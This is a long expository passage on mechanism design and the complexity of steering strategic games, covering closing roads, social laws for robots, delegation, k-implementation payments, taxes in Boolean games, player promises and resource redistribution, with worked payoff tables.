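The proof for linear delays builds Braess's network around a set of one-way streets that take no time to drive. One entrance and one exit are narrow roads, and the other entrance and exit are wide. The designer wants one path from the narrow entrance to the wide exit and another from the wide entrance to the narrow exit, with no junction in common. If such paths exist, closing every other street gives a travel time of 1.5. If the paths always meet, drivers can change paths at the meeting point and use both narrow roads, and no choice of closures gets the time below 2. A method that always came within a factor of less than 4/3 of the best time could therefore be used to decide whether separate paths exist,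 which is an NP-complete problem.

The result is about the worst case. Milchtaich (2006) shows that, with one origin and one destination, the paradox cannot arise if the network is series-parallel, meaning that it can be built up by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

Improving all the existing roads is safer than adding one. If roads delay traffic the way queues do, doubling every road's capacity makes the total travel time of drivers who choose their own routes no higher than a central planner could have achieved with the original capacities.

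### Laws for robots

Closing a road removes an action for everyone. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, study the same idea for robots programmed by different people. A single programmer can't control all the robots, and negotiating at every crossing would waste time. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose social laws, such as "keep to the right", which forbid some actions in some situations before anybody writes a program.

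In one case study, robots move on a square grid of n rows and n columns, and no two may occupy the same point at once. One law requires every robot to follow the same snaking path through the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring point.

Another law sends robots from a point near the bottom right corner to the top left corner by any shortest route, then back along the top row and the right-hand column. Robots that set out at different times are always at different distances from the starting point, so they don't collide on the way up. Every robot can reach any goal within 4n steps, or 400 on the same grid. A third law sets up a coarse grid of one-way streets. Robots must be able to see their immediate surroundings to follow it, but they can travel close to the best possible route when there are few of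 them for the size of the grid.

A law has to forbid enough actions to keep robots from blocking each other, but leave them enough to reach their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law useful if, for any two states on a list of important ones, each robot has a legal plan that will take it from the first to the second, whatever the others legally do.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. Limiting the number of transitions from each state to roughly the logarithm of the number of states doesn't help by itself. The problem becomes polynomial if, in addition, the list of important states has a fixed length, each plan passes through a predictable sequence of states, and the plans are very short. Dropping any one of these three conditions makes it NP-complete again. This hardness matters less than it would for planning a route, because a designer needs to find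 the law only once.

### Laws that players want to obey

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every programmer obeys the law. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) drops this assumption and looks for laws that no player wants to break while the others obey. Its players judge each action by its worst possible result.

He shows that a law allowing several actions can be stable when no law prescribing a single action for each player is stable. The game in the next table is modeled on his example. The table gives Ben's payoffs, and Ann's are the mirror image. The designer wants both players to get at least 1.

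| | Ben: A | Ben: B | Ben: C | Ben: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann: B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the law requires Ann to choose A, Ben breaks it by choosing D. If it requires her to choose B, he breaks it by choosing C. But if it bans C and D and lets both players choose between A and B, Ben doesn't know what Ann will do. C and D then each carry a risk of getting 0, so Ben obeys if he is cautious.

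The law deters a player who maximizes expected payoff less reliably. If Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann will choose A, his expected payoff from D is 1.2, so he breaks the law. The law deters him only if he thinks A and B are equally likely.

Some games have no stable law. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even when the designer has the full payoff table, whereas checking every single prescribed pair is easy. Tennenholtz's proof turns a formula into a game where players can make statements about its clauses or challenge a clause. A stable law has to allow exactly one statement about each clause, so that a challenge is always risky. The statements must also not contradict each other, so together they give values for the variables that make the formula true. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if one player has far fewer actions than the other.

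### Players who restrict themselves

Players can sometimes give up actions without a designer. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, study two players who may rule out some of their own actions over several stages and then choose from the actions that remain. A combination of actions is implementable by commitment if the players choose it in the last stage of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

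Ann and Ben can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by voluntarily giving up the option to talk. If Ann gives it up, Ben does best to keep it and talk. Giving it up at the same moment doesn't work either, because each would gain by secretly planning to keep it.

A third action can change this. In the next table, each row is a player's own action.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other retaliates |
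|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Retaliate | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Defecting is each player's best action whatever the other does, so without commitments both get 2. If Ann commits to cooperating, Ben defects and gets 6. If she instead rules out only defecting, then when Ben defects she prefers retaliating, which gives her 1, to cooperating, which gives her 0. Ben then gets only 1, so he does better to rule out defecting too. Cooperating is then best for both, and each gets 4.

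Ann's commitment works because she gives up defecting, the tempting action, but keeps the threat. Both players committing this way is an equilibrium, but so is neither player ruling anything out, because Ann would get 1 instead of 2 if she gave up defecting while Ben kept it. The good outcome is therefore only partially implemented.

Bade and colleagues characterize all the combinations that players can reach in this way, and find that the number of stages doesn't affect which ones are reachable. They also show that in some games, one of these combinations is better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the original game. However, in the games covered by the 2006 working paper version, they found that the outcomes of such commitments are generically inefficient, meaning that some other combination would almost always be better for both players, though cooperation in the table is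 an exception.

### Choosing who decides

A designer can also keep the same decisions in the game but change who makes them. *Delegating Decisions in Strategic Settings* (Dunne, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prime minister who must fill three ministries. The Finance minister decides whether to raise taxes, the Energy minister whether to phase out coal, and the Trade minister whether to join trade bloc A or B. The candidates are an environmentalist, a libertarian and a populist, and they care about the combined result of all three decisions.

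| Taxes | Coal | Bloc | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Keep | A | Libertarian |
| Same | Keep | B | Environmentalist, populist |
| Same | Phase out | A | Environmentalist, libertarian |
| Same | Phase out | B | Libertarian, populist |
| Raise | Keep | A | Environmentalist |
| Raise | Keep | B | Libertarian, populist |
| Raise | Phase out | A | Environmentalist, populist |
| Raise | Phase out | B | Environmentalist |

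The prime minister wants an equilibrium that at least two of the three approve. Four of the 27 ways to assign the ministries show how much the choice matters.

| Environmentalist | Libertarian | Populist | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Finance | Energy | Same taxes, phase out coal, bloc A |
| Energy | Trade | Finance | Raise taxes, phase out coal, bloc A |
| Energy | Finance | Trade | None |
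| Trade | Energy | Finance | Raise taxes, bloc A, and either choice on coal |

In the first row, only the populist dislikes the result. The populist controls only coal, and keeping it would lead to another result the populist dislikes, so nobody switches. In the last row, one equilibrium has majority support and the other pleases only the environmentalist. The libertarian decides on coal but dislikes both results, so has no reason to prefer the one the prime minister wants.

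Giving a player a decision adds to their actions, so the earlier facts apply. Before the appointments nobody can change anything, so all eight results are equilibria. Dunne and colleagues prove that giving a player a decision that nobody controls never creates an equilibrium, so the prime minister can only choose which of the eight to eliminate. Moving a decision from one minister to another can create one, because it also takes actions away from the first minister. If the environmentalist and the populist in the third row swap ministries, the game gains an equilibrium.

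Dunne and colleagues model such problems as Boolean games, with a variable for each decision, and distinguish two tasks.

- In weak delegation, the principal wants an assignment with at least one equilibrium that meets the goal. Choosing the assignment adds only another "there is" to the question of whether a Boolean game has an equilibrium, so the task is no harder than that question. Both are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.
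- In strong delegation, an equilibrium must exist and every equilibrium must meet the goal. There must be an assignment such that, for every combination that misses the goal, there is a switch that upsets it. The extra alternation makes the task complete for the third level of the hierarchy, even with three players.

Players may also trade decisions after the principal has assigned them. If everyone knows which result will follow from each assignment, there is always a stable assignment, meaning one that no group can rearrange so that all its members go from failure to success. To find one, the principal gives every free decision to a single player. If some group can improve on this, it must include that player, and the rearrangement gives all its members what they want. Players outside the group have no decisions to trade, so the new assignment is stable.

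There may be no stable assignment if groups also rearrange decisions when only some members gain and nobody in the group loses. Dunne and colleagues suggest that stability may mean concentrating power in a few hands, which many organizations would not accept.

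## Promising payments or levying taxes in a game that stays as it is

An outsider who can't close a road or remove an option from the ballot may still be able to offer money. In the neighbours' vote, the council's promise to Ann removed a bad equilibrium, and the council never had to pay her. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies what an outsider can achieve with such promises alone. The outsider cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what all the players do. A network manager who can't rewrite a communication protocol is in this position, and so is a broker who can't change an auctioneer's rules.

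Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that each player avoids weakly dominated actions (dominated actions, for short), so nobody has to predict what the others will do. The outsider's promises implement a set of desired combinations of actions if every combination of undominated actions belongs to that set. The cost of the promises is the largest total the outsider might have to pay when players choose undominated actions. If the cost is at most k, the promises are a k-implementation.

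### Promises that never fall due

Suppose Ann and Ben must each choose a fast or a slow server. A server is worth half as much to each of them if they both use it.

| | Ben: fast | Ben: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Ann: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for Ann to use the fast server and Ben the slow one, and also for them to do the reverse, so they may end up on the same server. The outsider promises Ann 10 if both choose the fast server, and Ben 10 if both choose the slow one.

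| With the promises | Ben: fast | Ben: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Ann: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Ann is now better off using the fast server whatever Ben does, and Ben is better off using the slow one whatever Ann does. So they use different servers, and the outsider pays nothing. To avoid favouring Ann, the outsider can decide who gets the fast server by tossing a coin before announcing the promises.

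The players have to believe the promise of 10, although the outsider hopes never to have to pay it, and the outsider has to see which servers they use. The players must also not collude, an assumption that Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) state explicitly in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*. If Ann and Ben both choose the fast server, they collect 16 between them instead of 10. Ann could give Ben part of her 13 to persuade him, and the outsider would then pay 10 for the outcome the promises were meant to prevent.

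### What one combination costs

Let z be the combination of actions the outsider wants, and let u_i be player i's payoff without any promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in a finite game where everyone has at least two actions, the cheapest promises that implement z cost

k(z) = the sum over all players i of max_a [u_i(a, z_−i) − u_i(z)],

where a ranges over all of i's actions, including z_i. For each player, the outsider pays the most that player could gain by switching alone.

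1. In a finite game, some undominated action dominates each dominated one. So if z_i is the only undominated action that i has left, it dominates all the others. It must therefore be at least as good as they are when everybody else follows z.
2. The outsider can't make the alternatives worse, because payments can't be negative. The only way to satisfy step 1 is to promise i at least their best gain from switching. This payment falls due when everyone follows z, so the total cost is at least the sum in the formula.
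3. That sum is also enough. The outsider promises each player exactly their best gain if everyone follows z, and a very large amount if they choose z_i while somebody else departs from z. Then z_i is never worse than any alternative, and it is better whenever somebody else departs. The large amounts never fall due.

So the outsider can implement a combination of strategies at no cost exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. Players would otherwise reach the equilibrium only if they expected each other to play it, but the outsider makes each player's strategy in it dominant.

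The formula also shows when paying is easier than banning actions. In the previous section's game with three rows and two columns, the designer had to ban two actions to make top and left the only equilibrium. Ann would gain 1 by switching away from that combination and Ben would gain nothing by switching, so an outsider with money can get the same result by paying 1.

### Two outsiders and two prisoners

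Eidenbenz and colleagues apply the formula to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option. Each prisoner can stay silent, testify against the other, or confess to a robbery they committed together, which gives the police enough evidence to convict both. Each prisoner's payoff is minus the number of years he spends in prison.

| | Ben stays silent | Ben testifies | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stays silent | −1, −1 | −4, 0 | −4, −4 |
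| Ann testifies | 0, −4 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |
| Ann confesses | −4, −4 | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |

Testifying dominates the other two actions, so both prisoners testify and serve three years each. The head of their gang would like them to stay silent, but each would then gain one year by testifying instead. He therefore promises each of them money worth one year if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a prisoner who stays silent while the other testifies. Total prison time then falls from six years to two. Subtracting the two years' worth of money he pays from the four years saved leaves a net benefit of two years, which Eidenbenz and colleagues call the leverage of the outcome.

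The police would like both prisoners to confess, and they can bring this about with promises they never have to keep. Both confessing is already a Nash equilibrium, because a prisoner whose accomplice confesses gets four years whatever he does. The police chief promises two years off the sentence to a prisoner who confesses while the other testifies, and freedom plus a reward worth one more year to a prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent. Confessing now dominates the other actions, so both confess. Neither promise then applies, and each serves four years instead of three.

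An outsider whom the players trust can bring about any equilibrium for free, including one that nobody would otherwise have played. Eidenbenz and colleagues call the damage an outsider can do in this way malicious leverage. They subtract any payments from it twice, because the outsider loses the money and the victims gain it.

### What the outsider can't see

The outsider in these examples knows every player's payoffs. If players have private information, promises can fail no matter how much the outsider offers. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which Ann receives a private signal and should choose "up" after one signal and "down" after the other. When Ben makes a certain choice, her payoffs are as follows.

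| Ann's signal | Payoff from up | Payoff from down | She should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7 | up |
| Second | 5 | 4 | down |

The outsider sees only her action, so the promise for "up" must be the same after both signals. To make "up" dominant after the first signal, the promise for "up" must exceed the promise for "down" by at least 7. To make "down" dominant after the second, the promise for "down" must exceed the promise for "up" by at least 1.

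Sometimes an outsider only needs to see whether the players' messages have the right form. In an auction of 20 goods with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, honest bidders would have to state a value for each of more than a million bundles. They may prefer to treat the goods as ten fixed pairs, which leaves about a thousand bundles. It is an equilibrium for everyone to bid honestly on those. The outsider can't check anyone's values but can recognize a bid that splits a pair. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that promising a large payment to everyone who keeps to the pairs, due only if somebody else doesn't, makes this way of bidding dominant at no cost. The result requires an auctioneer who never gives bidders goods that add nothing to their stated value.

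### When several outcomes will do

An outsider who would accept any of several outcomes can often save money by not insisting on a particular one. Suppose the outsider only wants to keep Ann from choosing the bottom row.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Ann: middle | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 11, 0 | 1, 0 |

In each of the four acceptable combinations, either Ann or Ben could gain at least 10 by switching, so by the formula, getting the players to choose a particular one costs the outsider 10 or 11. But if the outsider promises Ann slightly more than 1 for choosing the top row, that row is always better for her than the bottom one. The players may then choose any of the four, and the outsider pays little more than 1. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which the two costs are 2 and 11, and report that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

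When the target is a set of outcomes, the outsider has to decide which desired action should dominate each unwanted one. In the table, making the top row dominate is cheap, but making the middle row dominate would require promising 11 when Ben chooses left. The number of ways to match unwanted actions with desired ones grows exponentially with the number of unwanted actions.

Chen and colleagues (2023) work out when an outsider can keep each player to a list of permitted actions for free, apart from tiny sums to break ties. This is possible if, for every player and every action off that player's list, some action on the list does at least as well against every combination of the others' permitted actions. They call such lists a promise-Nash equilibrium. If each list contains one action, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

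Chen and colleagues suggest treating the permitted actions as the moral ones. Morality is then self-enforcing if nobody gains by acting immorally towards people who behave morally. This condition is stricter than Tennenholtz's for a stable social law, which assumed cautious players. His law banning C and D fails it, because when Ann plays one of her permitted actions, Ben gets 2 from D but only 1 from his permitted actions.

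### Finding the cheapest promises

It is easy to test whether given lists pass, but hard to find lists that pass within a larger set of desired actions. Researchers needed several attempts to prove that finding them is hard.

Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that finding the cheapest promises for a set is NP-hard. They turned a logical formula into a two-player game in which promises costing at most 2 were supposed to exist only if the formula could be true. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that such promises also exist for formulas that can never be true, and could not repair the proof.

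Monderer and Tennenholtz had also offered a fast method for an exact version of the problem, in which all the desired actions must remain undominated. The method promises a player the same amount in every desired combination and raises it until the unwanted actions are dominated. Uniform promises can cost more than necessary. If Ann needs 3 in one combination and Ben needs 2 in another, the outsider never has to pay more than 3, but uniform promises cost 5. Eidenbenz and colleagues found a game in which the method costs 5 when 3 is enough.

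Their own method is slow because it tries every way of matching unwanted actions with desired ones. Chen and colleagues found a flaw in this method too, because it overlooks cases where one desired action dominates another. They repaired it for games where the other players have enough unwanted combinations of actions. For each of a player's desired actions, the outsider picks a different one of these combinations and promises the player enough to make that action the best reply to it. No other action can then dominate the desired one, and the promises cost nothing because the others never play those combinations.

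Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, gave the first correct proofs that the original problem is hard. It is NP-complete with six players, and also with two players if a random mixture of actions can dominate an action. Both proofs require the outsider to have a budget above zero. Chen and colleagues then proved that the problem is NP-hard even with two players, a budget of zero and dominance only by single actions.

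Their proof starts from a puzzle with a list of items and a list of groups of three items, where every item belongs to exactly three groups. The puzzle is to decide whether some selection of the groups contains each item exactly once. In the corresponding game, each player has an unwanted action for every item and a desired action for every pair of an item and a group that contains it. The items are arranged in a circle. The outsider has no budget, so it can't promise payment for any combination of actions that might still occur.

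- Player 1 earns 2 by naming the same item as player 2. If player 1 uses a desired action, it must name the same group too. Suppose player 2 might still name item 5 with either of two groups. Whatever desired action replaces player 1's unwanted action for item 5, it falls short against one of them, and the outsider would have to pay the difference. So only one group per item can survive.
- Player 1's unwanted action for an item earns 1 if player 2 names a different item with a group that contains both. A desired action for the first item earns this 1 only if it names the same group. So if a group survives for one of its items, it must survive for all three.
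- Player 2 earns 1 by naming the next item in the circle after the one player 1 names. So if an action for one item survives, so does an action for the next, and the next, all the way round.

The surviving actions therefore assign one group to every item without conflicts, which solves the puzzle. If the outsider already knows a solution, it can eliminate all other actions without paying anything, by promising huge payments that apply only when the other player names a rejected group. The hard part is choosing the replacements, since there are no amounts to work out.

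Chen and colleagues also prove that the exact version is NP-hard with two players. With many players, the original problem is hard even when each player has only two actions and a payoff that depends on just three others.

Approximate answers may be good enough in practice. Deng and colleagues limit the payment to each player instead of the total, which changes the cost by at most a factor equal to the number of players. This version is also NP-complete, but they write it as a linear programme in which some variables must be 0 or 1, which standard software can solve. On 500 random two-player games with ten actions each, the cost found by this method was on average within 1% of that found by exhaustive search. Solving the programme took about three and a half minutes with 70 actions per player, whereas exhaustive search took almost ten minutes with nine.

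For the version with a limit per player, an algorithm finds the best promises in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table when the game and the desired actions have the right structure. Each player's actions run from low to high, and a player gains more from raising their action when the others choose higher ones. The desired actions also form an unbroken range for each player.

### Taxes on players who put their goals first

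Under k-implementation, a large enough payment can persuade any player to do anything. In *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) study games in which money has less influence. Each setting of a variable may have a cost, and a principal can add a tax to it. Players first try to make their goal formulas true and only then try to spend as little as possible, so no tax makes a player give up a goal they could achieve.

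Suppose Ben controls the variables q and r and wants at least one of them to be true, while Ann, who controls neither, wants q to be true. Setting q to true costs Ben 10 and everything else is free, so he sets only r to true, and Ann does not reach her goal. If the principal puts a tax of 11 on setting r to true, Ben sets only q to true instead, at a cost of 10. Ann then reaches her goal, and the principal collects no tax.

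The principal can use taxes to make an objective hold in at least one equilibrium if and only if some outcome meets the objective and no player whose goal is unmet there could reach it by switching alone. The principal taxes every setting that differs from that outcome, so nobody has a reason to switch. The taxes can be tiny if all settings cost the same. Otherwise, they never need to be more than slightly above the highest total cost that any player could incur.

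Taxes can also create an equilibrium where there was none. In another example adapted from Wooldridge and colleagues, Ann controls p, Ben controls q and Cara controls r. Ann is satisfied whatever happens, and she sets p to true because setting it to false costs her 1. As long as p is true, Ben wants q and r to be equal and Cara wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. When p is false, setting q to true is enough to satisfy Ben, and setting r to true is enough to satisfy Cara. A tax of 10 on setting p to true leads Ann to set it to false. Ben and Cara then set their variables to true, and everybody is satisfied. But if p had no effect on Ben's and Cara's goals, no tax could create an equilibrium.

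Taxes cannot always remove a bad equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben each control one variable, both want the two variables to be equal, and the principal wants both to be true. Setting both to false is an equilibrium under every tax, because a player who switched alone would lose the goal. In general, no tax can remove an equilibrium in which every player achieves their goal and would lose it by making any other choice. A tax changes only the price of an action, whereas a designer who redistributes the resources that actions require can make an action impossible.

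Deciding whether some tax leads to at least one good equilibrium is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like weak delegation. Wooldridge and colleagues place the stricter question, whether some tax leaves only good equilibria, at the same level, but their argument skips a step. Confirming that a bad outcome is not an equilibrium requires finding a switch that upsets it, which adds another "there is" after the "for every", as with strong delegation. Their argument therefore shows only that the problem is no harder than the third level.

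### When the players make the promises

Players can also promise payments to each other. Economists often expect such promises to lead to efficient outcomes, by the reasoning behind the Coase theorem. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, test this idea in a model with no private information and no bargaining costs. The players simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for every combination of actions. These promises are public and binding, and the players then choose their actions.

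In the main example, Ann and Ben can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

| | Ben contributes | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Ann doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither player contributes. If each player promises the other 2 for contributing, contributing becomes a weakly dominant strategy for both, and each ends up with 2.

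But Ann can do better with a different promise. Suppose Ben still promises her 2 for contributing, while she promises him 1.1 for every contribution, no matter who makes it.

| With these promises | Ben contributes | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Ann doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Ann's promise to pay for her own contributions works as a commitment not to contribute, because not contributing is now best for her whatever Ben does. Ben then does slightly better by contributing. Ann gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

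Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. For Ann and Ben it is 3 each, since either can pay the other slightly more than 1 to contribute alone. With two players, each can cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back, and can then add promises of their own. So in any equilibrium where promises aren't chosen at random, each player gets at least their solo payoff. That is impossible here, because the solo payoffs add up to 6 and the players can get at most 4 between them. They therefore choose their promises at random in every equilibrium, and the result is inefficient.

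Small changes in the payoffs can reverse this. Suppose each player gets 3 if both contribute and 1 if neither does, and if only one contributes, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each player's solo payoff is still 3, but mutual contribution now also gives each player 3, so promises can support it.

Promises can also destroy an existing efficient equilibrium. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's games, the players have an equilibrium that gives each of them 2, the highest total available. In two other combinations of actions, one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The efficient equilibrium doesn't survive because each player can use promises to steer play towards the combination that gives them 3.

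The same test gives different results for different kinds of business. If a steel mill dirties a laundry's washing and the laundry has no effect on the mill, the laundry can pay the mill to cut back to the efficient level. Two sellers who compete on price can sustain the monopoly price if each commits to paying the other half the monopoly profit for undercutting it. This is efficient for the sellers but bad for their customers. Two sellers who compete by choosing quantities can't sustain the monopoly outcome this way when demand is linear and production is free, because each has a solo payoff of at least 80% of the monopoly profit and they can't both earn that much.

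With three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes survives, and promises can also support any combination of actions that is at least as good for everyone as one of these equilibria. This is because players can make commitments that nobody else can afford to cancel. Suppose Ann promises Ben and Cara 100 each if she fails to contribute. To free her from this commitment, Ben would have to give her 200, but he would receive only 100. If Ann and Ben were the only players, he could cancel her promise by returning the 100.

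Ann and Ben can therefore solve their problem by bringing in Cara, even if she has no actions to choose and no interest in the public good. Jackson and Wilkie compare her role to holding a deposit in escrow. The solution fails if Ben and Cara work together, because as a pair they can return everything Ann promises them.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* reaches a more favourable result by letting players make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, much like the form the two prisoners could sign in the previous section. Every achievable payoff that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone is then an equilibrium payoff. These include the efficient ones but also many bad ones, so the result is only partial implementation.

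## Redistributing the resources that limit what players can do

In the previous section, Ann and Ben each controlled one variable and wanted the two to be equal, and no tax could stop them from both choosing "false". Now suppose that choosing "false" uses one unit of energy, choosing "true" uses none, and each player has one unit. Both choosing "false" is still an equilibrium. But if the designer moves Ben's unit to Ann before they play, Ben can only choose "true", and Ann matches him. Both choosing "true", the outcome the designer wants, is then the only equilibrium.

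Harrenstein and colleagues use the term "electric Boolean games" for Boolean games in which each setting of a variable has a cost, and players can make only choices whose total cost is within their endowment. Before play, the designer may divide the total endowment among the players in any way.

Players don't value energy for its own sake, so a player who uses a whole endowment to reach a goal is as satisfied as one who reaches it using none. Redistributing energy therefore leaves preferences unchanged and changes only which actions each player has enough energy to take. The designer can give energy to one player only by taking it from another.

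### Three switches

In an example from Harrenstein and colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cara each have a switch. Turning a switch off uses 2 units of a resource, and leaving it on uses none. The three of them have 3 units in total.

| Switches turned off | Total cost | Who succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nobody |
| Ann's | 2 | Ann, Ben |
| Ben's | 2 | Ben, Cara |
| Cara's | 2 | Ann, Cara |
| Ann's and Ben's | 4 | Ann, Cara |
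| Ann's and Cara's | 4 | Ben, Cara |
| Ben's and Cara's | 4 | Ann, Ben |
| All three | 6 | Everybody |

If each player has 1 unit, nobody can do anything, so all the switches stay on and nobody succeeds. If the designer gives all 3 units to Ann, she turns her switch off, because she fails if she leaves it on. That is the only equilibrium, and both she and Ben succeed.

The best outcome, with all three switches off, takes 6 units, so no division of 3 units can achieve it. With 6 units, the designer could give each player 2, which would make the best outcome the only equilibrium.

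### Eliminating an outcome

Finding a suitable division is easy with three switches, but players can hold fractions of a unit, so there are infinitely many possible divisions. Even in whole units, 100 units can be divided among five players in about 4.6 million ways.

Many divisions allow exactly the same choices, so the designer does not have to consider them all. Harrenstein and colleagues show that with n players, multiples of 1/n of a unit are enough if costs and the total are whole numbers and no cost is negative. Whole units would not be enough. If Ann and Ben each need 1 unit to do something and there is only 1 unit, giving each of them half stops both, but giving the whole unit to either one lets that person act. Trying every division is still impractical, because there are about 2.7 billion ways to divide 100 units among five players in multiples of 1/5.

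A designer can find out whether any division stops an outcome v from being an equilibrium by checking only the n divisions that give everything to a single player. If v is an equilibrium under all of these, it is an equilibrium under every division. To prove this, suppose v is not an equilibrium under some division. There are two possible reasons.

- Some player can't afford their part of v, which must therefore cost more than zero. If the designer gives everything to somebody else, this player has nothing and still can't afford it.
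- Some player can afford a switch that would turn failure into success. If the designer gives everything to this player, they can still afford the switch. Either they gain by making it, or v has become unaffordable for somebody else.

In both cases, v also fails to be an equilibrium under one of the n divisions.

This definition makes elimination easy, because if anybody spends energy in v, the designer can eliminate v by leaving that person with nothing. Harrenstein and colleagues therefore also ask whether a division can keep v feasible and still give somebody a reason to deviate from it. Again, checking n divisions is enough. Each gives one player as much energy as possible and the others exactly what their parts of v require.

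In the outcome where only Ann's switch is off, Cara fails but would succeed if she turned hers off too. If the designer has 3 units, Ann needs 2 of them, which leaves at most 1 for Cara, too few to turn off her switch. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium under every division that makes it feasible. With 4 units, the designer could give Ann and Cara 2 each. Cara would then turn her switch off, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium under that division.

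Each of the n checks can still be slow, because a player with 20 variables has about a million choices. Both kinds of elimination are NP-complete. They are in NP because one player's profitable switch proves that a division works, and a computer can verify that switch quickly. The problem is hard even if energy plays no role. If no choice requires energy and the total is zero, there is only one division, and the question is whether v fails to be an equilibrium of an ordinary Boolean game, which is NP-complete.

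Starting from an outcome that is currently an equilibrium doesn't make the task easier. Harrenstein and colleagues prove this by adding a player who controls no variables but holds all the energy, and by requiring the others to use energy for every departure from v. The others have no energy at the start, so v is an equilibrium. Once the designer gives them the energy, they are back in the original game.

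### Making an outcome an equilibrium

Let E be the total endowment, c_i(v) the cost of player i's part of v, and c(v) the sum of these costs. A player who fails in v has a profitable switch if another choice would let them succeed while the others keep to v. Harrenstein and colleagues settle three cases of the construction problem directly.

1. If E is less than c(v), no division makes v affordable.
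2. If some player has a profitable switch that costs no more than their part of v, no division works, because anyone who can afford v can also afford the switch.
3. If neither of these applies and some player has no profitable switch, v can become an equilibrium. The designer gives the others exactly what their parts of v cost and gives this player the rest. The others can't afford their profitable switches.

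An outcome in which at least one player succeeds always falls under one of these cases. In the remaining case, nobody succeeds in v, and everybody could succeed by switching to something more expensive. Let d_i be the cost of player i's cheapest profitable switch. The designer can then make v an equilibrium exactly when

c(v) ≤ E < d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n.

A division makes v an equilibrium if and only if it gives every player i at least c_i(v) and less than d_i. Adding up these limits over all players shows that the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because the designer can first give each player c_i(v) and then divide the remainder in proportion to the gaps between c_i(v) and d_i. The remainder is less than the sum of the gaps, so no player reaches d_i.

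For the outcome with all three switches on, c(v) is 0 and each d_i is 2, so the designer can keep everybody idle with any total below 6. With 6 units or more, at least one player must have 2 and will use them. A designer would want everybody idle only if their aims differed from the players', for instance to save energy.

Construction is coNP-hard, because when all choices are free it is the same as checking whether v is an equilibrium of an ordinary Boolean game. Harrenstein and colleagues also place it in P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given instant answers to NP questions, such as "does Ann have a profitable switch that costs at most 50?"

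The conditions above imply a tighter limit, because whenever construction is impossible, there is a short proof of it. Either v requires more than E, or one player has a profitable switch that requires no more than their part of v, or we can pick a profitable switch for each player so that the switches together require at most E. A computer can check any of these quickly, so construction is in coNP and is therefore coNP-complete.

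### Players who contribute what they own

Energy is a single resource, but people often own different things that are useful only in combination. *Individual Resource Games and Resource Redistributions* (Troquard 2017) studies games in which each player owns items and contributes some of them to a common pile. Players succeed if the pile is enough to make what they want. Some items are processes, such as a breadmaker that turns flour into bread. Troquard describes the items in linear logic, where a proof uses up its assumptions, so the same flour can't make bread twice.

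Each player's success is judged separately, so one loaf in the pile satisfies two people who each want a loaf. The games therefore model shareable goods better than goods that only one person can consume.

Suppose Ann owns a pear and wants an apple, while Ben owns an apple and wants a pear. The designer can swap their fruit before play. The effect depends on whether players can discard surplus items and whether they prefer to contribute less when it makes no difference to their success.

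| Assumptions | Equilibria before the swap | Equilibria after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus is harmless, players care only about success | All four combinations | Both contribute |
| Surplus is harmless, players prefer to contribute less | Nobody contributes | Both contribute |
| Surplus spoils the result, players care only about success | All except both contributing | All except nobody contributing |
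| Surplus spoils the result, players prefer to contribute less | Nobody contributes | Exactly one contributes |

If extra resources in the pile do no harm, the swap works well. Before the swap, neither player's contribution affects their own success. Afterward, each player can succeed only by contributing. If extra resources spoil the result, Ann succeeds only when the pile contains an apple and nothing else, so she and Ben can never both succeed.

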